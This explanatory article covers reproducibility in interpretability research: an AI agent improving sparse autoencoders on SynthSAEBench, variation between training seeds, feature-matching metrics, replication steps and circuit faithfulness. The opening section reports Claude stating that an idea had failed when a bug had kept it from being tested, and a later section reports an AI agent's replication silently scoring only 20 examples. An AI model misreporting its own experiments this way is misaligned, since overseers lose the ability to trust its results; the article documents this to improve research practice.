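In early 2026, one of the developers of *SynthSAEBench* asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on that benchmark. Its artificial data contain 16,384 known features, so an SAE can be scored directly. One score, F1, measures whether features fire at the right times, and another measures how closely their directions match the true ones. Training an SAE on the benchmark takes about 20 minutes on one GPU. Claude repeatedly chose an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result, while the developer occasionally edited a list of suggestions.

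The best existing SAE had an F1 of 0.88. Claude raised it to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching a classifier trained directly on the correct answers. The match in directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84, and the practical ceiling for an SAE of that width is about 0.87. Some improvements came from the developer's suggestions or existing code, such as starting with a large $k$ and lowering it during training. On its own, Claude adapted a 2010 method that refines the feature activations in a second step, and added a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed inputs. Another researcher's Claude agents independently reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which drops active features that don't help the reconstruction.

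The developer couldn't show that the gains carried over to real language models. On those models, the refinement step seemed to break SAEs at the strength that had worked best on artificial data, and at lower strengths its effect was too small to separate from noise. *SAEBench* metrics often gave conflicting results. Testing one change properly, with several seeds and L0 values, could cost more than $1,000.

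An agent can try far more ideas than a person, which increases the risk of selecting lucky results. If it tests 100 changes that do nothing, the best will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average by chance. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent run a similar search on language-model training, the last "improvement" was a different random seed. Logs also need checking for experiments that never took place. In one of the SAE runs, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude reported that the idea had failed.

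A large gain in F1 on *SynthSAEBench* is unlikely to be pure luck, but it may depend on the particular artificial data. The developer suspected this and planned to build a set of artificial models with different properties. Keeping some of those models hidden from the agent until the search is over would provide a first test that takes little compute, before any runs on a real language model.

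## Separating the effect of a setting from variation between seeds

Before attributing a change to a setting, researchers need to know how much runs with identical settings differ. If a researcher lengthens the sparsity warmup, retrains an SAE and finds that half of its features are new, the warmup may not be the cause. Paulo and Belrose found that more than half of the features differed between SAEs trained identically except for the seed.

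### Why identical settings give different features

Each feature starts in a random direction, and its final direction depends on that start because the SAE loss has many local optima (sets of weights that no small change can improve). Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation they found to these optima, though they note that one might have expected different optima to share more features.

The order of the training data can matter too, since early batches affect which features get large updates first. The main seed studies, by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, used the same data in the same order for every SAE and varied only the starting weights. Changing the order as well could add to the variation they measured.

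Rounding on graphics processors also causes variation, because the order of additions can change between runs. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Most rounding differences are far smaller, but in a TopK SAE even a small one can change which of two nearly equal features makes the top $k$, and that change carries into later updates. PyTorch has deterministic settings that prevent much of this variation, but they usually slow training.

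These small differences have lasting effects because many dictionaries (sets of decoder directions) fit the same data about equally well. Some differ only in the order or scale of their features, but others contain different features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two concepts that always occur together.

When an SAE has more capacity than the data needs, training can arrive at more solutions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, built artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160. The SAEs scored 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the true features but only 0.77 for similarity to each other, because several learned directions could represent the same true feature.

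Gerasimov and colleagues describe a geometric cause of differences between runs. If several concepts lie in one plane within activation space, any two directions in the plane that aren't on the same line are enough to describe every point in it, so different runs can learn different pairs. They tested this on 32-dimensional artificial data in which 80 features had independent directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. The independent features reappeared in nearly every retrained SAE, but those in the plane did so only about 25% of the time.

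### What a fixed seed achieves, and what it hides

A fixed seed makes a rerun possible and can make comparisons more precise. In *Refresh or Realize?* (2026), a study of generative models, the two versions under comparison received identical batches and random noise, so the batches and noise could not explain a difference between the versions. Even so, at one setting the sign of the difference changed from seed to seed, so a study with one seed could have reported either an improvement or a decline.

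A shared seed can also create agreement between SAEs. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Balagansky and colleagues used it to match features between adjacent layers, with good results. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, so the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

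Keeping the same seed doesn't guarantee the same starting point once a setting changes. If a researcher doubles the number of features, the program draws more random numbers for the weights, which also changes the data order if the same generator shuffles the data. Using separate seeds for weights and data keeps the data order fixed and lets researchers measure each source of variation by itself.

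### Matching the features of two SAEs

Researchers usually compare two features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

Identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. Suppose SAEs A and B have three features each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
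| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

A1 clearly matches B1, but A2 and A3 are both closest to B2. The mean maximum cosine allows this shared match because it averages the highest value in each row, which gives (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.83. Averaging the highest value in each column instead gives 0.78, so Jedryszek and Crook combine both directions.

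One-to-one matching gives every feature a different partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total. Pairing A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.30 = 2.05. Pairing A2 with B3 and A3 with B2 gives 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.75 = 2.30, the highest total of the six possible pairings, with an average of 0.77. For thousands of features, researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying them all. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of features, so four times as many features can take 64 times as long.

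Song and colleagues propose a score called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It is the one-to-one average with absolute values, where $\pi$ is a pairing of the $m$ features:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

The example scores 0.77 on this measure as well. Because of the absolute value, a feature and its exact opposite count as a perfect match. This is questionable for most SAEs because their activations can't be negative, so the two features would push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

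Many papers report the fraction of features above a threshold instead of an average. Paulo and Belrose match the encoder and decoder directions separately. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In the example, if the encoders give the same pairs but A3's encoder has a cosine similarity of only 0.55 to B2's, then only A1 counts as shared.

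| Rule for a shared feature | Features that pass |
|---|---|
| Nearest decoder direction above 0.7 | 3 of 3 |
| One-to-one decoder match above 0.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Same partner for encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 1 of 3 |

The choice of rule can matter even more in practice. In one of Jedryszek and Crook's experiments on handwritten digits, 48% of features had a nearest match above 0.7, but under 2% passed the strict rule. The encoder requirement may explain most of that gap, because when Gerasimov and colleagues used only decoders and switched from nearest matches to one-to-one matches, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

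The threshold of 0.7 is a convention, but it has some support. Song and colleagues had a language model describe matched features and rate the descriptions' similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3.

### Baselines from random dictionaries

A mean maximum cosine of 0.3 may indicate no agreement at all. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.036 for $n = 768$. But the mean maximum cosine is calculated from the best match among many candidates. Among 16,384 random directions, the closest to a given feature typically has a cosine of 0.14, about 3.95 standard deviations above zero.

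*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Bright Liu, ICML 2026) derives a formula for this baseline from the statistics of extreme values. The formula's predictions were within 0.03% of measured baselines for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

Scores given as multiples of the random baseline are hard to compare between models. Liu reports agreement of 0.73, or 2.44 times random, for SAEs in 128 dimensions, which implies a baseline of 0.30. Even perfect agreement would then be only 3.3 times random, compared with about 7 times in the 768-dimensional example. The share above 0.7 avoids this problem in 768 dimensions because random directions practically never reach 0.7, which is 19 standard deviations from zero.

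Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. Two SAEs might agree because they share an architecture or text, rather than because of anything the language model learned. To check this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and few of the features reappeared reliably across seeds. Automated interpretability could still give these SAEs high scores, so a researcher who relied on descriptions alone might have accepted their features as meaningful.

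*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compares the cosine similarities of its matched features with those from two random dictionaries of the same size. It also reports how strongly the activations of matched features correlate, because two features can have similar directions and still fire on different inputs.

Reconstruction scores also need a baseline. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a decoder with 1,024 random directions, frozen during training. Using 16 directions at a time, this decoder explained 78% of the variance in one set of satellite-based data, compared with 70% for the first 16 principal components (the best fixed set of 16 directions). A new seed changed the variance explained by the trained SAEs by less than one percentage point.

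### Which SAEs are steadier

The 42% figure from Paulo and Belrose comes from SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M. SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. On Pythia, the shared percentage fell with wider SAEs and larger values of $k$, and rose with longer training.

They also trained seven more of the smaller SAEs. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some features may never reappear.

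At similar sparsity, Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty steadier than TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found the opposite. The table gives their PW-MCC scores for two models, next to the share of stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2. A stable feature is one that reappears in at least 95% of retrained SAEs. (A gated SAE calculates separately whether a feature fires and how strongly.)

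| SAE type | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma-2-2B | Stable features, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 52% |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 | 52% |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 | Not tested |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 | 62% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 | 81% |

Dead features probably explain part of the conflict. PW-MCC averages over all features, and dead ones may match no better than chance. If 60% of an SAE's features match at 0.85 and the other 40% are dead features that match at 0.14, the score is 0.57. Song and colleagues found many dead or very rare features in their ReLU SAEs and few in their TopK SAEs, and concluded that such features lowered the ReLU score.

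Tuning may explain some of the rest. Song and colleagues chose the settings with the highest PW-MCC for each design. On Pythia, the best ReLU setting used the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. The large jump for JumpReLU between the two models also suggests that the ranking depends on the setting.

SAEs with more stable features can explain less of the variance. The ReLU SAEs in the GPT-2 column explained 83%, compared with 89% for TopK at about the same L0. JumpReLU looks like a better compromise, with more stable features than TopK and 88% of the variance explained.

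Song and colleagues recommend choosing $k$ by training SAEs with several values and comparing their PW-MCC. In their artificial data with eight active features, recovery of the true features was best at $k = 8$ and fell faster below that value than above it, so they advise erring slightly on the high side.

On Pythia, however, the highest PW-MCC came at $k = 20$, the lowest value tested. This could be misleading, because an SAE whose L0 is too low might learn the same mixed features with every seed. Song and colleagues similarly warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction may mean $k$ is too low.

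### Which features reappear

Common features vary much less between seeds than rare ones. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia, features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their matches, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent features.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to study individual features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. About 52% of features were stable, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of the other SAEs.

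They then switched features off to see how much each group mattered. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team more than compensated by switching off four unstable features for every stable one. Switching off the unstable features still barely affected the reconstruction or the language model's predictions, while switching off the stable ones did clear damage.

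Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. These are averages, though, and a rare feature could still matter a lot on the few tokens where it fires.

The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features described another SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. Different runs seem to divide up the same region of activation space in different ways, much as in the artificial plane. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove every unstable feature arises this way.

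### More data and longer training

In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, more data kept raising the share of features that matched the 500-million-token reference SAE, even after reconstruction had come close. These shares use the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

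These figures may overstate the agreement between different seeds. The paper lists three pairs of matched features as examples, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both SAEs (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). If the starting weights were independent, the chance of a matched pair sharing a number would be at most about 1 in 16,000, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights.

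It is also unclear whether the amount of data alone explains the rise. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation once. With their batch size of 2,048, one pass through 5 million tokens takes about 2,400 steps and one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be right. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, some of the difference came from shorter training.

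Liu varied training time and found a similar gap. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the data). At that point, the decoder directions from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs before levelling off at 0.73. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, another ICML 2026 paper, reports that longer training improved agreement between decoders sooner than agreement between activations.

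Measuring at the wrong moment can also make SAEs look more consistent than they are. When Liu resampled dead features, similarity between seeds rose to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics, not to anything the SAEs had learned. Resampling may have caused it by pointing dead features in different SAEs at the same badly reconstructed inputs. Measuring agreement at several points in training would reveal such a spike.

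Longer training doesn't remove all instability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the share of unstable features fell as training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, but levelled off at about 8%.

### Does instability undermine claims about features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. They accept that perfect agreement on real data is hard to reach, but argue that scores around 0.8 are high enough to make consistency a standard requirement.

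Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose no two different combinations of at most $k$ features produce the same activation. If the data contain enough different combinations and the SAE reconstructs them perfectly, only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its features. The catch is how much data the theorem asks for. It guarantees uniqueness for a suitable set of this many examples:

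$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

For their small test, with 16 features and $k = 3$, the theorem's guarantee requires 940,800 examples, but they used 50,000. For an SAE with 16,384 features and $k = 20$, it requires about $10^{133}$, so the theorem can't guarantee a unique dictionary for a real language model. Fewer examples may be enough, as they seem to have been in the small test, where TopK SAEs scored 0.97 for recovery. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also notes that the classical uniqueness results don't directly cover SAEs.

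Song and colleagues also answer the objection that demanding stability could stifle exploratory work. They see value in exploring features from a single run, but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured stability. They tell those who care more about circuits (the larger mechanisms that features form) that a circuit is hard to verify if its features change from run to run.

How much instability matters depends on the claim. If researchers claim that adding a certain direction makes a model write about medicine, they can test that direction in the model, and it doesn't matter whether another SAE would find it. If they claim that the model itself treats medicine as a single unit, a feature that rarely reappears across seeds is weak evidence. If they claim to have listed all of a model's features, the seed studies are strong evidence against that claim.

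Results that are consistent across seeds can still be misleading. The ultralow-density features in Nanda's replication had the same encoder direction with every seed and no apparent meaning. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data. All of them reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of true features, which typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest learned feature. The SAEs all failed in the same way, which neither their reconstruction nor their similar behaviour would have revealed.

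### Comparing two settings

To isolate the effect of a setting, researchers can train several seeds with each value and compare the features from every pair of runs. Suppose they train five SAEs with a short warmup and five with a long one. That gives 10 pairs with the short warmup, 10 with the long one and 25 mixed pairs. If the average similarity is 0.80 within each group and 0.79 for mixed pairs, the warmup has little visible effect on the features. If the mixed pairs average 0.60, changing both the warmup and the seed alters the features more than changing the seed alone.

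The pairs aren't independent, because one unusual run affects every pair it belongs to. A simple test is to shuffle the "short" and "long" labels among the runs and count how often the shuffled labels give a gap at least as large. With three seeds per setting, there are only 10 ways to split the six runs into two equal groups, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. With four seeds per setting, there are 35 ways, so the p-value can fall to about 0.03.

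For a score that each run gets separately, such as reconstruction error, the number of seeds depends on the size of the difference $\delta$ compared with the standard deviation $\sigma$ between seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, each setting needs about

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

In one of their artificial tests, Song and colleagues varied how the true features were grouped. Average recovery was 0.742 with one group and 0.746 with 100 groups, with a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.0065. They treated the two scores as the same, since they could hardly have distinguished them with three seeds. Testing for a difference of 0.004 would take about $15.7 \times (0.0065/0.004)^2 \approx 42$ seeds per setting. At Karvonen's price of 20 cents for a small SAE, the 84 runs for both settings would cost about $17.

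Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take only three or four seeds per setting. The formula gives two, but it underestimates the number needed when there are so few seeds. A standard deviation estimated from three seeds is also uncertain, and the true value could be several times larger. Using the same seeds for both settings can reduce the number of runs needed if the paired scores tend to rise and fall together.

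Claims about a single feature need a different number of seeds. If a feature reappears in all three of three retrained SAEs, its reappearance rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at least 95% would take 59 reappearances in a row. Three seeds can therefore show that a feature is not a fluke, but not that it is stable as Gerasimov and colleagues define the term.

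*PhysSAE* committed to its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules by writing them into the analysis code and storing a timestamped fingerprint of that code before training the networks for the final test.

### The null step for SAEs trained on successive checkpoints

Some researchers train an SAE on each of several successive checkpoints of a language model to see how the model's features change. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) does this with a method called SAE-Track. It reports that feature directions keep drifting after the features take on a recognisable meaning, and settle only late in training.

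In such a series, each SAE usually starts from the weights of the previous one. From one checkpoint to the next, the language model changes, but the SAE also gets more training, which can move its features even if the model stays the same. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, describes a way to measure the effect of this extra training. The researcher retrains the original model's SAE with the same recipe on activations from that unchanged model, so any drift in this "null step" comes from retraining.

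For example, suppose a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.900 with its earlier version after a real step, and 0.905 after a null step. Drift is one minus the cosine, so it is 0.100 for the real step and 0.095 for the null step. Retraining alone therefore produces 95% as much drift as the real step. The release lists a figure of this kind for JumpReLU SAEs on one layer. It appears to mean that retraining accounts for 95.1% of the drift, or 91.3% after correcting for features that had stopped changing.

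The null step needs several seeds, and the release includes about a dozen for each of four layers. Drift from retraining can build up over several steps, so a longer series needs a null series of the same length for comparison. The release includes null series of seven steps, with three seeds per layer. All of these seeds vary only the SAE training. The real series all follow the same sequence of language-model checkpoints, so the release has no data on how much the drift would vary if someone fine-tuned the language model again.

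## Replicating a published interpretability result and tracing a mismatch

Once researchers know how much a result varies between seeds, they can judge whether a second group's different number is a failed replication or ordinary variation. The second group should choose its metric and tolerance before making that comparison. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, fixed both in advance for 100 papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, to test how well AI agents reproduce them. For each paper, they picked the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim, and recorded its metric, reported value and tolerance. For an SAE paper that covers twelve layers, the target might be the L0 and reconstruction error at one of them.

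### The replication ladder

A replication can go through five steps, each of which keeps less of the original than the one before.

| Step | What a match shows | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Load the published weights and recompute the metrics | The files are the right ones, and the measurement rules are complete | Different test text, counting rules or scaling, or the wrong file |
| Rerun the training | The record of the run is complete | A missing setting, a changed package, or hardware that rounds differently |
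| Retrain with new seeds | The result doesn't depend on one seed | The original seed was lucky |
| Reimplement from the text | The text is sufficient, and the result doesn't come from a bug in the original code | A gap in the text, or a bug in either program |
| Change the model or data | The finding holds more widely | A limit on its scope, or settings that don't suit the new model |

Recomputing the metrics needs no training and usually takes little time. If the results don't match the paper's, the two groups are measuring different things, and comparing a newly trained SAE with the paper's numbers is pointless until they fix that. A rerun's training log should closely match the original's from the first step, so a researcher who sees a clear departure can stop the run early.

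If five SAEs are retrained to check a published score, that score should fall within about three standard deviations of their average score, at the 95% level. The margin is wider than the usual two because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. A published score that beats all five isn't suspicious in itself, because this would happen one time in six if all six runs were equivalent, and more often if the authors had published their best run.

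A reimplementation is most informative when it succeeds, because two programs written separately rarely contain the same bug. Nanda's replication of the 2023 Anthropic paper is an example. A researcher who only wants to know whether a finding is true can start with a reimplementation and go back to the earlier steps if it fails.

Before changing the model, researchers need to decide what would count as the same finding. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines which parts of a claim about one model might carry over to others. An SAE feature's role might carry over, even though its number can't and its layer may not. Finding a feature for Arabic script in layer 9 of one model and layer 14 of another would support the claim that such models represent Arabic script, but count against the claim that they do so in layer 9.

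### Finding the cause

When a step fails, checking the measurement first takes the least work. Each group's evaluation code can score both SAEs. If the two programs give the same SAE different scores, the groups measure differently. If the programs give matching scores for each SAE, the SAEs themselves differ, and the cause is in the training.

The researcher can then compare the two resolved configurations line by line and cross out differences that can't matter, such as the name of the output folder. If the original group published its training log, the researcher can narrow down the remaining differences by finding where the two runs diverge.

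| First visible difference | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Loss at the first step | Inputs, scaling, initial weights, loss formula |
| Loss over the next few steps | Optimiser, learning rate, order of the data |
| L0 or share of dead features, partway through | Schedules, revival of dead features |
| Final metrics only | Measurement rules |

Suppose a paper reports an SAE with an L0 of 60 and 2% dead features. A second group trains its own version from the paper's description and gets an L0 of 38 and 21% dead features.

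The group first runs its own evaluation on the published weights. The L0 is 60, which matches the published value, but 5% of features are dead instead of the published 2%. The group had counted dead features over 1 million tokens, while the authors had used 10 million. When the group also uses 10 million, the dead share falls to 2% for the published SAE and from 21% to 16% for the group's new SAE.

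Three differences between the configurations could matter: input scaling, learning-rate warmup and sparsity warmup. Both SAEs output almost nothing at first, so the reconstruction error logged at the first step is close to the average squared length of the inputs. This error is 768 in the published log and 192 in the new one, so the new group's inputs are half as long. With an L1 penalty, halving the inputs shifts the balance between reconstruction and sparsity as much as doubling the sparsity coefficient would, which explains the low L0. After the group scales its inputs, L0 rises to 59 and the share of dead features falls to 14%.

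That leaves the two warmups. The group trains three seeds for every combination. The table gives the share of dead features averaged over the seeds, which differ by about one percentage point.

| | No sparsity warmup | Sparsity warmup |
|---|---|---|
| No learning-rate warmup | 14% | 11% |
| Learning-rate warmup | 12% | 2% |

Adding learning-rate warmup to the group's own configuration removes 2 points and adding sparsity warmup removes 3, so neither seems to matter much. Dropping learning-rate warmup from the published configuration adds 9 points and dropping sparsity warmup adds 10, so each seems to explain most of the gap. These results are consistent because the settings interact. Adding both removes 12 points, which is 7 more than the sum of their separate effects. A group that changed one setting at a time in its own configuration, reverting each before trying the next, would have missed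 the cause.

When the list of differences is long, the researcher can switch half of them to the original values, check whether the mismatch disappears, and keep halving. If one of 16 differences is responsible, four comparisons are enough to find it, provided its effect is clearly larger than the variation between seeds. Halving fails in cases like the warmups above, because a half that contains only one of the two barely changes the result. The order of changes also affects how much of the mismatch is attributed to each cause, as it did in the corrections to the Kaplan–Hoffmann scaling laws.

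Sometimes the search doesn't find a cause. Afzaal and colleagues still had reproducibility problems after following published advice on what to document. Knowing which differences the group has ruled out still helps later readers.

### Checks on published interpretability work

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reruns interpretability research and applied it to 30 projects. People wrote ten of them, and AI agents produced the other 20, ten by replicating published findings and ten by working on open questions. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, often because of missing packages or code that handled the model's internals wrongly. The standard was strict, since a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs, and one of the checks was for redundant code.

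In one of these failures, an AI agent had replicated a finding about how GPT-2 predicts acronyms and reported a score of 0.66 for how well a small part of the model matched the whole. The checking agent got 0.72 in all three runs. The mismatch arose because the original code scored only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention, while the checking agent followed the written method and used the full dataset. The human expert who reviewed the same project found no problem.

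The repositories written by people had simpler faults. One lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket. Anyone who tried to run the files would notice these faults in minutes, but reviewers often don't have time to try. The human experts in this study took 2.2 hours per project on average.

### Circuits depend on how researchers look for them

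The acronym project was about a circuit, and papers on circuits often leave many research choices unstated. A language model consists of parts, such as attention heads (which move information between tokens), and connections between them, called edges. A circuit is a small set of parts or edges that researchers believe carries out one task. The best-studied circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2023, is in GPT-2 small and completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

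To test a circuit, researchers run the model on a sentence and replace the activations of everything outside the circuit. This is called ablation. They then measure how much of the model's behaviour survives. In this case they compare the scores that the model gives to the right and wrong names:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{right}} - \text{score}_{\text{wrong}} \text{ (circuit only)}}{\text{score}_{\text{right}} - \text{score}_{\text{wrong}} \text{ (full model)}} \times 100\%$$

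At 100%, the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the full model does. A negative value means the circuit favours the wrong name. Wang's group reported 87%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole parts | Substantially higher |
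| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average over prompts | Lower |
| Replace activations at every token position, not only at those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the average replacement from more prompts | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. If Wang's group had seen those scores, they would have had much less confidence in the circuit and might have chosen different edges. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier papers on circuits and similar methods and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

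The order of averaging, in the last row of the table, can change the faithfulness score substantially. Suppose the full model's score differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2.25 for both, so faithfulness is 100%. Averaging the percentages instead gives (87.5% + 200%) / 2, or 144%. The second sentence dominates because the full model barely distinguishes the names there, so the denominator is small. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that the extremely poor scores circuits get on some sentences mostly come from defining faithfulness as a per-sentence percentage, not from faults in the circuits.

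The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues looked at an earlier test in which none of three circuit-finding algorithms fully recovered the right edges in tiny models whose workings were known exactly. One edge in the answer key carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. The edge belongs in the circuit if it is ablated with zeros, which destroy that information, but not if it is ablated with activations from another prompt, which leave it unchanged. The answer key was based on zeros, while the algorithms used activations from other prompts. After Miller and colleagues corrected the key and made all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

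### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when only the sample of prompts changes. They made 100 versions of each dataset by drawing prompts at random with replacement, and ran the same circuit-finding method on each. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of the same size share about 72% of their edges.

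Changing the method can have a much larger effect. In one task, a small Llama model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt. The table below shows the results from three versions of the same method. The last column is calculated from the published sizes and Jaccard indices.

| Replacement activations | How scores combine across prompts | Edges in circuit | Edges shared with the first circuit |
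|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Sum | 28 | 28 |
| From a corrupted prompt | Sum | 16 | 16 |
| From a corrupted prompt | Median | 10 | 3 |

The first change only removed edges, but the second left a circuit with little in common with the original. All three circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so this common measure of quality barely distinguished them. Readers would find it very hard to reproduce the circuit from a paper that didn't explain how it combined the scores.

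Researchers also choose how to corrupt the prompt, for example by adding random noise to the model's input. Méloux and colleagues found that the circuit in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise. They recommend testing several amounts and reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest a minimum average of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable; their own average was 0.56.

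Better scoring can remove part of this variation. A standard method called EAP-IG moves the model's input from the corrupted prompt to the original in $K$ small steps. It multiplies the total change in an edge's activation $a$ by the average gradient $g$, which measures how strongly the output responds to that activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each small change by the gradient at that point:

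$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{new method: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and stays the same in the second, where the gradient is 0. The output changes by 2. The new method gives 2, but EAP-IG gives 1. When Wu and colleagues drew several samples of 1,000 prompts, the new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

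Changes of wording are a harder problem. Wu and colleagues tested how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that circuits for different sentence templates fell into two groups that shared almost no edges. They doubt that a complete circuit for a task can be found, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Méloux and colleagues seem to disagree, since circuits in their study had an average Jaccard index of 0.80 after paraphrasing. But they averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between templates, and they didn't paraphrase the verb task.

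A circuit therefore needs a configuration as much as an SAE does. The configuration should include the prompts and their templates, the corruption method, the replacement activations, the scoring method, the metric and the order in which it is averaged, and the rule for how many edges to keep.

### Whether shared code and data help

Exact matches are rare even when researchers try to keep everything the same. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) cites a finding from *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) that only 14% of 513 pairs of original and reproduced scores were identical. Many of the differences in that review were small. In one case, four of six scores matched exactly and the other two were within 0.1 percentage points.

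The direction of the mismatches may matter more than their number. *From Guidelines to Practice* (Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel, 2026) reports that the reproduced score was worse than the original in 59.2% of cases. Chance alone should produce about as many better scores as worse ones. One would expect this imbalance if researchers tend to publish their luckier runs, but faults in the reproductions could also cause it.

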